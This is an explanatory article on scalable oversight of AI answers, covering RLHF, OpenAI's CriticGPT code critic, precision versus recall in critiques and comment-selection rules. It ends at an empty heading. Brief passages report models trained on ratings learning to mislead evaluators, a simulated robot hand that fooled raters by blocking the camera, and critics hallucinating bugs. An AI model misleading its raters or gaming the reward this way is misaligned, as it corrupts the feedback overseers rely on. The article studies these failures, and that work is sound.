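# Critiques, code execution and search as aids to human raters of AI answers

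## How people rate AI answers and why they need help

Chatbot developers train their models partly on human judgement. People called raters read a model's answers and say which they prefer, and the developer then adjusts the model to give more answers of the preferred kind. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Some raters are anonymous crowdworkers, and others are programmers or writers on contract. They miss many errors, so researchers have tried to help them by showing them criticisms written by another model, letting them run code, and giving them search results to check answers against.

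### The training loop

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which trained models to summarise Reddit posts, described the procedure in a form that later work has largely kept. The model being trained is called the policy.

1. The developer collects prompts and samples several answers to each, from the current policy and sometimes from older versions or human writers.
2. Raters see the answers in pairs and pick the better one.
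3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, on those choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, and training adjusts it until the numbers predict which answer the raters picked.
4. The policy writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

The developer can then go round again with the improved policy. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the standard formula that connects scores to choices. For a prompt x and two answers y₁ and y₂, the predicted chance that a rater prefers y₁ is

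P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

where r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Equal scores give a 50% chance. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Only the difference matters, so the scores carry no absolute meaning.

In step 4, most developers also subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) defines the total reward as the reward model's score minus λ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from where they began. That stage used 137,000 prompts from an existing dataset and 369,000 generated by a model. Because the reward model scored the answers, any mistakes raters made in step 2 carry over to many answers that no rater will see.

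When raters miss a mistake, training can teach the model to repeat it, because the training signal is whether a rater accepted an answer, not whether the answer was correct. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) includes a request for a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT's answer converts the path to its full form and checks whether it starts with "/safedir". The code is tidy, handles errors and comes with a usage example, but it will also open files in a directory called "/safedir_old", because that path starts with the same characters. Suppose a rater misses this flaw and prefers the answer to a clumsier one that does the check properly. The reward model then has one more example in which tidy code with a prefix check wins. After enough such choices, that pattern scores well, and step 4 pushes the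 policy towards writing it.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes the same risk for current systems: once people cannot evaluate the output reliably, their feedback can reward behaviour that only looks good. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found in an experiment that training on ratings made models better at misleading evaluators.

Rating errors do less of this damage when different raters make them on different answers, because the errors partly cancel out. Jain and colleagues had 475 people judge whether sentences from Google's Gemini models were accurate, and their individual verdicts were right 75.1% of the time. Taking the majority verdict on each sentence raised that to 80.6%, but the majority was still wrong on almost a fifth of the sentences. More votes per sentence (each had about 5.5) might have helped a little, but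 voting doesn't remove the errors that raters share, and those are the ones a reward model can learn as a rule.

### What raters run short of

Raters often work fast and are not always asked to check facts thoroughly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* gives one minute as an example of how long untrained, anonymous users spend on an evaluation. In 2023, guidelines for contractors working on Google's chatbot, then called Bard, included the line "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check," according to Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'*; one training example concerned doses of a blood pressure drug. Conditions had not obviously improved two years later. casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) reprints Varsha Bansal's investigation into the people who rate Google's AI,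 in which one rater's time limit fell from 30 minutes a task to 15. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words per response.

A Google spokesperson, quoted in Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, replied that the ratings help to measure its systems but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, hurried ratings distort Google's picture of how good its models are rather than the models themselves, which is still a significant problem.

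Haste also changes the criteria raters use. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that employers often pay per example, which gives raters a reason to cut corners. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that tired or unmotivated raters may fall back on a rule of thumb such as "longer is better", which the reward model then learns.

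More time would not fix everything, because raters often lack the relevant knowledge. Google's contractors could once skip prompts far outside their expertise. In December 2024 Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* relayed a TechCrunch report that the company had told them to stop skipping such prompts. The programmers in the study by McAleese and colleagues worked under much better conditions. They had a median of five years' Python experience, could run code and turn down tasks, and spent around fifty minutes on each example. They still caught fewer planted bugs than the models did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this, in order of importance, to the programmers' shorter reviews, their unfamiliarity with particular libraries, and the difficulty of some of the bugs.

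Raters can't find some flaws by reading an answer carefully, because the evidence is elsewhere. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a similar problem in robotics. Researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, using ratings from people who saw only flat images of the scene. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked like a grasp on screen. In text, an invented date looks just like a real one, and a function that fails on empty input looks the same as one that doesn't.

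### What each kind of help supplies

The general problem of supervising models under such limits is called scalable oversight, a term that goes back to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. Researchers at Google DeepMind now prefer the term amplified oversight because, as Jain and colleagues explain, "scalable" can also suggest oversight of a very large number of inputs. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* sets the aim that a person should give feedback as good as they would give if they understood all the model's reasons for its output and had unlimited ability to reflect, which is far beyond what a rater can do with a critique and fifteen minutes.

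The "/safedir" function shows what each aid gives such a rater. A critique gives claims about what is wrong with an answer. It is written by a critic, a model that reads the question and the answer, and it usually consists of several comments, each tied to a passage. Here the critic, CriticGPT, commented on the line with the prefix check that similarly named directories would get through. The rater now knows where to look, but the comment could be false.

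Running code lets a rater see what it does. If the rater creates a folder called "/safedir_old", puts a file in it, calls the function and sees the file open, there is little room to dispute the bug. But a run tests only the inputs someone thought to try, and a rater who never thinks of a similarly named folder will see no error.

Search supplies documents, such as the Python manual, which describes what the string check does, or a security guide, which may warn against using it on paths. For a claim about history or medicine, a document may be the only evidence available. The rater still has to decide whether the source is reliable and whether it is relevant to the answer.

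### Is checking a flaw easier than finding it?

Using critiques to help raters assumes that a critique is easier to evaluate than the original answer. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) state this assumption explicitly in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, and give the example that verifying a bug in code is easier than finding one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives the example of a legal contract several thousand pages long. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to confirm that it does what the client wanted. If a second model flags a few lines and describes what is wrong with them, a lawyer can judge those lines quickly.

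One test task in the study by Saunders and colleagues shows exactly how much checking a critique can save. The task is to choose true or false for nine variables so that every clause in a long logical formula holds. A wrong answer breaks at least one clause, and the critique identifies one, such as "not g, or f, or a". A person can check the critique by looking up three values. If g is true and f and a are both false, the clause fails and the whole answer is wrong, even if every other clause holds.

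Saunders and colleagues connect this with complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to solve and to check. Plain ratings let a developer train for answers that a person can recognise as good, even if that person could not have written them. With a critic, the developer can instead aim for an answer in which a person finds no valid flaw, whichever critique they read alongside it. In principle, this extends training to harder problems. But the condition covers every possible critique, so although one valid critique is enough to show that an answer is flawed, a few failed ones show only that this critic found nothing on this attempt.

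The assumption fails in several situations. Sometimes checking a critique is as hard as answering the original question. Saunders and colleagues imagine asking a model how to solve climate change. Judging a critique of the answer may require complex economics, and judging the economics may require predictions about the climate. Sometimes the rater cannot tell that the critic is wrong, because a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a sound critique of a bad one. The rater may then over-rely on the critic and accept its error. Finally, some bugs spread across many lines of a program, so a critic cannot point to one short passage. McAleese and colleagues say they did not investigate that case.

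Some flaws may also be impossible to put into words. Saunders and colleagues tested for this in 2022 by comparing how well their models could tell good answers from bad ones with how well they could write critiques that exposed the bad ones. The models were better at telling answers apart on summaries and the logic task, but better at writing critiques on addition and reading-comprehension questions. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to spot code that people had tampered with, and looked at the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong. Critics still caught the planted bug in about 54% of them. So a critic may have something useful to say about an answer that a model fails to flag as bad. Inexpressible flaws are a serious worry, but their extent is hard to estimate.

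### Three ways to measure help

Researchers can measure how well people spot flaws by planting one and counting how often people find it. In the study by Saunders and colleagues, writers produced summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw and recorded what it was. Other people then looked for problems with no time limit. They found the intended flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with model critiques, each give or take five points. This measure is fairly clean because judges tend to agree on whether someone mentioned a particular flaw, but it doesn't cover false alarms unless the experimenter counts those separately. Planted flaws also differ from natural ones. The bugs that contractors inserted for McAleese and colleagues were more severe, and harder for people to catch, than bugs that raters had already noticed in ChatGPT's code.

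Accuracy against ground truth is a stricter measure. The experimenter compares the rater's verdict on an answer with a correct verdict from an independent source, such as a test suite. A rater who overlooks a bug is marked wrong, and so is one whom a bad critique talks out of a correct verdict. Critiques did less well by this measure. McAleese and colleagues gave contractors two solutions to a hard programming problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, along with a critique of each. The contractors had twenty minutes and could not run code. The critiques did not significantly help them pick the right solution. The researchers suspect the contest was uneven, because they had sampled many solutions to build the test, while the critic got a single attempt and could not spot the resulting bugs.

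That critic was an early model the size of GPT-4. In 2025 Jain and colleagues got a better result on a different task, using search evidence as the aid. Their AI fact-checker alone was right on 87.7% of sentences. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when people took over the sentences it was unsure about, and to 91.3% when those people also saw the search evidence. Measuring accuracy this way requires trustworthy verdicts to compare against, which Jain and colleagues took from high-quality human raters. For the hardest questions, where help matters most, there may be nobody who can supply them.

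The easiest option is to show people two critiques of the same answer and ask which is better. It also gives the weakest evidence, mainly because the judge has the same limits that made help necessary. A rater who cannot tell whether an obscure claim is true may still prefer the critique that makes it, perhaps for its style, and is unlikely to notice a serious problem that both critiques missed. McAleese and colleagues raise all of these concerns, and found that contractors often disagreed about which critique was better overall. The contractors agreed more when they had a description of a known bug. In the 2022 study, people agreed on comparisons of critiques about 75% of the time, no more often than on comparisons of answers. One would expect more agreement on critiques if they were much easier to judge.

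### Precision and recall

A critic that finds more flaws also tends to raise more false alarms, so recall and precision measure the two separately. Suppose a program has five bugs serious enough to affect its rating, and a critic writes eight comments. Four describe real bugs, three describe bugs that don't exist, and one is a nitpick, true but too minor to matter. Recall is the share of real problems that the critic reported, which is four out of five, or 80%. Precision is the share of reported problems that are real, which is four out of eight, or 50%, if the nitpick counts against the critic. A more cautious critic that makes two comments, both about real bugs, has a precision of 100% and a recall of 40%. A rater using the cautious critic still has three bugs to find, but doesn't have to throw out four comments as with the first critic.

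Precision also depends on how good the answers are. Suppose a critic raises an alarm on 80% of flawed answers and 10% of sound ones. If 50 answers in 100 are flawed, it raises 40 correct alarms and 5 false ones, for a precision of 89%. If the policy improves until only 10 in 100 are flawed, the same critic raises 8 correct alarms and 9 false ones, and its precision drops to 47%.

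## How CriticGPT was trained and what it did for human code reviewers

CriticGPT, which wrote the comment on the "/safedir" function, is a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that McAleese and colleagues trained to criticise Python code. They wanted it to find more real bugs and raise fewer false alarms, and they tested it with the contractors who rated answers for ChatGPT. Their findings, published in June 2024, concern the models of that time.

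CriticGPT's training followed the same loop developers use for a chatbot, with critiques in place of answers. Contractors compared critiques, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. Unusually, for most of the training examples, a contractor had first deliberately inserted bugs into the code.

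### Inserting the bugs

The researchers started with ordinary ChatGPT training data. They selected responses in which at least half the lines were Python and kept only the largest block of code from each. A contractor then inserted a subtle bug into the code and wrote a description of it as if they had just caught it in a code review. McAleese and colleagues call this step tampering.

They illustrate it with a request for a function that makes a list of n lists. ChatGPT's code builds each inner list separately, with `[[] for _ in range(n)]`. The contractor changes this to `[[]] * n`. Testing the function by printing its output won't reveal the problem, because if n is three, both versions print three empty lists inside a fourth. But the altered version creates only one inner list and refers to it three times, so a user who adds an item to the first list will also find it in the other two.

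Next the contractor had to check that the bug was hard enough to catch by running a critic on the altered code three times. The critiques could differ because a model's output varies between samples. If the critic missed the bug at least once, the contractor could submit it. Otherwise, the contractor was supposed to think of a trickier one.

This is a fairly low bar. If a critic catches a certain bug 80% of the time, the chance that it catches the bug in all three samples is 0.8³, or 51%, so the bug passes the check on about half of attempts. A bug that the critic catches 95% of the time passes only 14% of the time. The rule removes the easiest bugs but leaves many that a critic usually finds, and OpenAI didn't enforce it strictly. Even so, McAleese and colleagues report that it made the bugs noticeably subtler, both for critics and for the research team. They also replaced the contractors'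 critic twice during the months of data collection, so many of the bugs had got past ChatGPT and many others past an early CriticGPT.

A critic could have learned to spot signs of editing instead of bugs. To check, the researchers trained classifiers to tell altered code from correct code. Small classifiers did poorly, which suggests that the contractors' edits left no obvious trace.

### Ranking the critiques and training the critic

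The contractor who had inserted the bug then saw four critiques of the altered code. Three came from models. The fourth, which the researchers call the gold critique, was the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor scored each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions:

- Did it point out the inserted bug?
- Did it miss any clear and severe problem?
- Did it contain at least one nitpick?
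- Did it contain at least one fake problem (a hallucinated bug)?
- How concise was it?
- How good was it overall, relative to the other three?

The contractor also wrote a short justification, and more experienced reviewers checked a sample of each contractor's tasks, typically about 14%. Contractors tended to rate their own critiques more highly than independent judges did, though they occasionally admitted that a model's critique was better.

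The separate questions were necessary because a critique can be good in some ways and bad in others. One might describe a serious bug correctly but add a false claim, while another makes two small complaints that are both true. Contractors had to weigh these qualities in the overall score, and were told to favour critiques that were accurate, comprehensive and concise and that avoided nitpicks. The reward model learned to predict only this overall ranking, so CriticGPT's balance between finding bugs and avoiding false alarms comes largely from contractors' preferences. Nobody had worked out which balance would produce the best ratings of code.

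McAleese and colleagues publish total and average token counts for their data (a token is a word or a piece of one). Dividing the totals by the averages gives roughly 7,300 altered answers with three model critiques each, and 5,700 unaltered answers with four each. The researchers describe the altered answers as the large majority of the training data, which is hard to reconcile with these estimates unless they counted or weighted the data in some other way. They also trained the reward model on as many ordinary ChatGPT comparisons as their computing budget allowed.

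The critic then trained against the reward model with proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that John Schulman and colleagues published in 2017. The critic writes critiques for a batch of programming answers and the reward model scores them. PPO makes the words in critiques that scored better than expected more likely, and makes the words in disappointing critiques less likely. It also limits how much the critic can gain from a single large change. In the usual version, the training objective for each word is

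min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where A is how much better the critique did than expected, and ρ is the word's new probability divided by its old one. The clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, a common choice, then a word in a good critique earns no further credit in that round once its probability has risen by 20%. Without such a limit, a few lucky scores could pull the model a long way in a bad direction. Over many rounds, a critique that explains the shared inner list becomes more likely, and one that complains about the function's name becomes less likely, provided the reward model has learned to score them that way.

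In use, CriticGPT also relied on a search procedure that picked the final critique from 28 candidates, with about four comments on average.

OpenAI used much more data and computing power to train the ChatGPT in the study than to train CriticGPT, so comparing the two understates what the critique training achieved. The researchers therefore trained another version of ChatGPT with amounts closer to CriticGPT's. On bugs that people had found in real ChatGPT code, CriticGPT without the search procedure beat this version on both precision and recall. This is good evidence that practice at criticising code makes a model a better critic than general chatbot training does. CriticGPT was more comprehensive than the full ChatGPT only when it used the search procedure.

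### Why it helped to know the bug

In the list example, suppose one critique explains that all the inner lists are the same object, and another says that the name `n_lists` isn't very descriptive. The contractor who inserted the bug can tell immediately which critique is better. Someone new to the code would first have to work out what multiplying a list does in Python, and might well decide that both complaints are plausible.

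The contractors' answers fit this explanation. McAleese and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Agreement was clearly highest on whether a critique had caught the known bug, and lower on whether it was comprehensive or contained a nitpick or a fake problem.

This suggests that inserted bugs help more with recall than with precision. A contractor who knows about the shared inner list can easily tell whether a critique mentions it, but that knowledge doesn't help them check whether the critique's other three comments are true. If contractors accept some false comments, the reward model will learn to accept them too.

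The researchers also trained critics without any altered code, using only comparisons of critiques on unaltered answers. These critics did much worse, both on inserted bugs and on bugs that people had found in ChatGPT's code. The researchers suspect that disagreement between contractors produced a worse reward model. Another possible reason, which they mention when explaining why they chose tampering, is that many ordinary answers have no serious bug, so a critic learns less from comparisons of their critiques. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. It is also weaker evidence than the rest of the study, because GPT-4 did the grading instead of people and the result applies to one fairly small training budget. But the drop was large on both kinds of bug, so I see no good reason to doubt that the altered code helped.

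### The trial with code reviewers

To test whether CriticGPT helped people, McAleese and colleagues asked contractors to review code and write their own critiques. The contractors were the experienced programmers described earlier, and they came from the pool OpenAI used for training ChatGPT. They could run code and consult reference manuals, and they took around fifty minutes per critique. They declined only 4% of tasks, mostly because the text wasn't in English or the task was broken.

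Some reviewers started with an empty form. Others started with a critique from CriticGPT, and could keep, reword or delete each comment and add new ones. They often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded them or added their own. So assisted reviewers mostly filtered CriticGPT's output and did less searching for bugs it had missed.

Other contractors then judged the critiques, but never their own work. They saw four critiques of the same code side by side, without knowing who or what had written them, and could refer to a description of the known bug.

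The trial therefore measured how good a critique looked to another contractor who knew about one of the bugs, not whether CriticGPT helped reviewers rate the code more accurately, which is what matters for training a policy. OpenAI's public summary, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), states that people with CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time", but that figure is the share of comparisons in which a second person preferred the assisted critique. When the researchers measured verdicts directly, on competition problems, critiques gave no significant help.

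### Results on inserted bugs and on bugs people had found

The reviewers worked on two sets of code. The first was held back from training and contained bugs that contractors had inserted. The second was code that ChatGPT had written for real requests. An earlier rater had found a clear problem in each of these answers and given it a low score.

Both sets of bugs bias the comparison between CriticGPT and human reviewers. CriticGPT had trained mostly on inserted bugs, so the inserted set closely resembled its training data, although the three-sample check had removed some of the bugs that critics find easiest. The other set favours the human reviewers, because a person had already found every bug in it.

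Contractors preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs. CriticGPT caught far more of these bugs than unassisted reviewers did. ChatGPT also did when it was only prompted to write a critique, so some of the advantage over people came from the underlying model and not from the special training.

The margins were smaller on bugs that people had already found:

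| Comparison | How often contractors preferred the critique named first | 69% interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against unassisted reviewer | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| Assisted reviewer against unassisted reviewer | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |

A rate of 62.8% corresponds to odds of about five to three. The intervals are narrow partly because they cover 69% rather than the usual 95%, which makes them about half as wide. A 95% interval for the assisted reviewers would run from roughly 56% to 65%, which is still above 50%. Contractors therefore did prefer the assisted critiques, but they chose the unassisted one in about two comparisons out of five.

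The ratings for comprehensiveness and false claims explain the preference. On both sets of bugs, assisted reviewers wrote comprehensive critiques substantially more often than unassisted reviewers did. Their critiques were no more comprehensive than those CriticGPT wrote alone, but they contained fewer hallucinated bugs and nitpicks. Unassisted reviewers made the fewest false or petty claims, and ChatGPT made the most. McAleese and colleagues concede that CriticGPT's rate of such claims was "still quite high".

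This is what one would expect from reviewers who mostly kept or deleted comments. Deleting a false comment makes a critique more accurate, but only a new comment can cover a bug that CriticGPT missed. CriticGPT can avoid false claims on its own by making fewer comments, but it then misses more bugs. The researchers tried several such settings, and on bugs that people had found, assisted reviewers still achieved a better balance between avoiding false claims and catching bugs than CriticGPT did at any of them.

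It is less clear whether contractors much valued the improvement. Assisted reviewers had a slightly lower win rate against unassisted people than CriticGPT did, 60.4% against 62.8%. The gap is small enough to be chance, and the published win rates don't include a direct comparison of the two. Still, they provide no evidence that contractors preferred critiques a person had cleaned up, as might be expected if those critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and contained fewer false claims. Contractors may care more about how many problems a critique covers than about an occasional false comment, or they may not always notice that a comment is false.

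### The file-path critique, comment by comment

The full critique of the "/safedir" function shows the kind of critique an assisted reviewer had to evaluate, though it comes from a set of sample outputs, not from the trial. CriticGPT commented on three parts of GPT-4's code and ended with a general warning.

CriticGPT's comment on the prefix check is right. It covers both the similarly named directories discussed earlier and the possibility that users could exploit symlinks, which are files that redirect to another location. GPT-4's code converts the path to its full form but does not follow symlinks. Someone could put a link inside "/safedir" that leads to a password file elsewhere, and the function would open that file.

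But CriticGPT's suggested fix solves only one of the two problems. It recommended `os.path.commonpath`, which compares paths folder by folder and so can tell "/safedir" from "/safedir_old". This doesn't protect against symlinks unless the code first resolves them with `os.path.realpath`. The comment did mention "a more robust method" as an alternative, but a reviewer who accepted `os.path.commonpath` without checking it would leave the code vulnerable to symlinks.

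In another comment, CriticGPT criticized the line that opens the file in read mode for ignoring users who need to write to files, and warned about opening files without a specific mode. The request did not include writing, and read-only access is the safer choice in a function meant to restrict access. McAleese and colleagues describe the weaker comments in this critique as overstating the severity of other issues, but this comment is also partly wrong, because the line does specify a mode.

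The comment on error handling has more merit. GPT-4's code catches every kind of error, prints a message and returns nothing. CriticGPT wrote that the message could expose sensitive details and that catching everything could hide faults. Both can happen. Exposing details could be serious on a public website, but it hardly affects the rating of a short function that prints to the programmer's own screen.

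CriticGPT's critique ended with "these issues must be addressed", as if all three were equally important. A good reviewer would keep the comment on the prefix check, delete the one on read mode, and tone down or delete the one on error handling. This takes some knowledge of Python, but much less than noticing the prefix problem without the critique.

False comments can be harder to dismiss when they depend on details of a particular library. In another sample, CriticGPT reviewed a person's code for encrypting and decrypting text. It correctly noted that the code throws away the authentication tag, a short value that lets the recipient check whether anyone has altered the message. It also claimed that the programmer had imported the encryption library under the wrong name instead of its "preferred" one. The researchers say that at least one comment in this critique is a hallucinated bug, but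 they don't specify which. The claim about the name is the most likely candidate, because the library comes in two editions and the programmer used the normal name for the standard edition. The warning has some basis, as that name can clash with an older, insecure library. Both comments are worded with equal confidence, and a reviewer unfamiliar with these libraries would need to look up the naming issue.

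### How far the results apply

Every program in the trial contained at least one known bug, so the false-claim figures are hard to apply to ordinary rating work. Many answers there are sound, and any serious complaint about a sound answer is a false alarm. The trial can't show how often CriticGPT would have persuaded a reviewer to mark down good code, though OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing hallucinated problems.

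The bugs were also a selective sample. Contractors had invented one set and raters had already noticed the other, so neither included natural bugs that people overlook, which do the most damage in training. McAleese and colleagues found signs that the inserted bugs had shaped CriticGPT's critiques. Before they added the search procedure, it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among those bugs. They suggest training models to insert the bugs instead, which might produce mistakes closer to those a model makes naturally.

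The programs were short. The altered answers averaged about 400 tokens, perhaps a few dozen lines, and 95% had 660 tokens or fewer. No task involved several files or required a reviewer to navigate a larger project, so faults caused by interactions between files could not have come up.

The results also don't show that CriticGPT was better than good programmers. The researchers say it is "surely possible" to find people who could outperform it. They chose these contractors as representative of the people who produced OpenAI's training data. That is a sensible comparison for a company deciding whether to give those people a critic, but we can infer little from it about how much a specialist in the relevant library would have gained.

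The researchers did not train a new policy on ratings from assisted reviewers. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better training data, but noted that this could fail if a critic introduced consistent biases of its own. In a Wired interview excerpted by MIT News, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an MIT professor who was not involved in the study, said that CriticGPT "might be a stepping stone" to more effective feedback in the long run.

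OpenAI's later work partly supports his view. In June 2024, OpenAI said it was beginning to build models like CriticGPT into its rating process. Eighteen months later, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues wrote in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025) that CriticGPT had shaped their methods but had been designed for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". Maja Trębacz worked on both projects. The newer reviewer is a version of GPT-5 trained for programming. It can read a whole project and run code, while CriticGPT saw only a question and a short answer. In tests on recent changes to popular open-source projects, people judged its comments less likely to be wrong or unimportant than those of a standard GPT-5 that saw only the changed lines.

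The newer system mostly helps programmers check changes before they go into a project, rather than helping raters produce training data. Trębacz and colleagues report that programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. This suggests that many of the comments were worth acting on, though a programmer may change code to satisfy a mistaken comment or ignore a correct one. They report no trial comparing people with and without the system, so their results don't show whether the modest advantage that CriticGPT gave its human reviewers in 2024 has grown.

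## Catching real errors without adding false ones

McAleese and colleagues saw the trade-off between recall and precision throughout their 2024 work on CriticGPT. Longer critiques were more likely to mention any given bug, but also more likely to contain a nitpick or a hallucinated bug. Models that hallucinated more often also caught more bugs.

### Why longer critiques contain more of both

The explanation is mostly arithmetic. A critic is surer of some comments than of others, and if it puts the surest ones first, each further comment is less likely to be right. Suppose its first comment has a 90% chance of being correct, the next has 70%, and so on down to 10%:

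| Comments in the critique | Chance that the last one is correct | Real problems, on average | False claims, on average | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 2 | 70% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 80% |
| 3 | 50% | 2.1 | 0.9 | 70% |
| 4 | 30% | 2.4 | 1.6 | 60% |
| 5 | 10% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 50% |

Lengthening a critique from three comments to five catches 0.4 more real problems but adds 1.6 false claims. Recall rises with each increase in length, so a developer who counts only the bugs caught will always prefer the longer critique.

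McAleese and colleagues recorded whether a critique contained any false claims, not how many, which also puts longer critiques at a disadvantage even when their individual comments are just as reliable. If every comment has a 90% chance of being true, a critique with two comments has a 19% chance of containing a false one, and a critique with eight has a 57% chance.

With newer models, asking for more comments can quickly bring diminishing returns. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected bugs that developers had confirmed and fixed, and traced each to the change that introduced it. They had AI reviewers examine that change without telling them it contained a bug. The default instructions asked only for important findings, while another version asked for a comprehensive review. On bugs that people had caught before the change went into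 the project, the comprehensive version raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average number of comments from 2.72 to 3.90, and the share of bugs it caught in its first five comments from 65.6% to 71.3%.

Claude Opus 5 went from 5.76 comments per review by default to 9.26, but the share of known bugs it found in its first ten comments rose only from 86.0% to 87.2%. Over a hundred reviews, it would write about 350 extra comments and find roughly one more known bug. The other comments weren't necessarily false, because the researchers checked only whether a reviewer found the bug they already knew about. The models also ranked their comments well. When a reviewer found the known bug, it was among the first three comments 89% of the time, so someone who read only those three would miss few of the known bugs that reviewers found.

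A critic can also raise more false alarms by becoming stricter. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested whether GPT-4o, a model from 2024, could judge if programs met their requirements. On MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, when the prompt asked for an explanation as well as a verdict, the number of faulty programs that GPT-4o accepted fell from 19 to 0, but the number of correct programs it rejected rose from 184 to 451. It wrongly faulted programs for missing requirements that nobody had stated, for runtime failures that would not happen, and for minor issues of style or speed. A model that has to explain its verdict may look for faults to explain.

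### Force Sampling Beam Search

Reinforcement learning alone had made CriticGPT conservative, so it made fewer false comments but missed more bugs. McAleese and colleagues wanted to adjust its caution without retraining it. Their method, Force Sampling Beam Search, develops several candidate critiques at once, makes the critic keep commenting, and uses the reward model to discard weak results.

1. The program adds the marker that opens a quotation to the critique. This forces the critic to quote part of the answer and comment on it. The program samples four continuations.
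2. The reward model scores the four critiques, and the program keeps the best two.
3. The program reopens both critiques. It removes the marker that ends the text and deletes the last paragraph if that paragraph contains no quotation, which gets rid of general closing remarks. It then opens a new quotation and samples four continuations of each critique.
4. The program repeats the scoring, selection and sampling until it has completed four rounds.
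5. From the critiques of all four rounds, it picks the one with the highest value of

reward score + length modifier × number of quotations

The first round produces four critiques and each of the other three produces eight. The program chooses from all 28, so it can still pick a short critique from the first round.

The length modifier sets how much reward score the program will give up for an extra quotation. Suppose one critique scores 1.0 and has two quotations, while another scores 0.7 and has four. With a modifier of 0.15, they tie:

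1.0 + 0.15 × 2 = 1.3

0.7 + 0.15 × 4 = 1.3

The shorter critique has the higher total when the modifier is below 0.15, and the longer one does when it is above 0.15. At 0.10, the shorter critique totals 1.2 and the longer one 1.1, and at 0.20 they total 1.4 and 1.5. In the "/safedir" example, a low modifier would favour a critique that covered only the prefix check, if the reward model scored that critique higher. A high modifier could favour a critique that included the weak complaint about read mode.

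The researchers tested four modifiers, which produced CriticGPT critiques averaging two, three, four or five quotations. The standard version used the one that averaged four. They also ran the search with ordinary ChatGPT as the critic, with averages of four to seven quotations. ChatGPT became more comprehensive but never reached high precision, so the search doesn't replace training the critic.

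The method depends heavily on the reward model. If the reward model has learned to accept certain false comments, choosing the best of 28 critiques makes those comments more likely to be selected. Still, the scores were useful in a separate test on general ChatGPT answers. When the researchers prioritized answers whose critiques had scored highly, the chance of finding a real problem rose and the rate of hallucinated problems fell.

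McAleese and colleagues considered it too expensive to find the length modifier that produces the best training data, because they would have had to collect a separate set of ratings at each setting and train a model on each set.

### When a comment is worth showing

In December 2025, Trębacz and colleagues published a rule for deciding whether a code reviewer should show a comment. They want comments that maximise

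P(correct) × cost saved − checking cost − P(incorrect) × false-alarm cost

Say a correct comment saves a programmer 60 minutes, any comment takes 5 minutes to check, and a false alarm wastes another 10. If p is the chance that the comment is correct, its expected value in minutes is

60p − 5 − 10(1 − p) = 70p − 15

This is positive when p is above 15/70, or about 21%. A comment that is probably wrong can therefore be worth showing if it concerns something serious.

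How often a comment must be right to be worth making depends mostly on how much time a correct one saves. For a typo that would take up 6 minutes later, the comment has to be right about 94% of the time. For a fault that would take up ten hours, 2.5% is enough. This is why Trębacz and colleagues say that a correct comment about style may have negative value, and give the example of a typo in someone's personal research notebook.

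The rule applies to each comment separately, so a critique's average precision can be misleading. In the table above, the critique with five comments has a precision of 50%, far above the threshold. But its last comment has only a 10% chance of being right and loses 8 minutes on average, so the reviewer should stop after four comments.

OpenAI can't measure all of these quantities well. The reviewer has to estimate its own chance of being right, and an overconfident one will show too many comments. The tenth false alarm of the day also probably does more harm than the first, because by then the programmer may have stopped reading. Trębacz and colleagues call their balance "an opinionated guess", and they let teams change it through written instructions.

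People who rate a chatbot's answers often have less time. The Google rater with 15 minutes per task could check three comments at 5 minutes each, but would then have no time to read the answer. If a rater believes a false comment, the result is a wrong rating, which may be worse than losing ten minutes.

### The Codex reviewer

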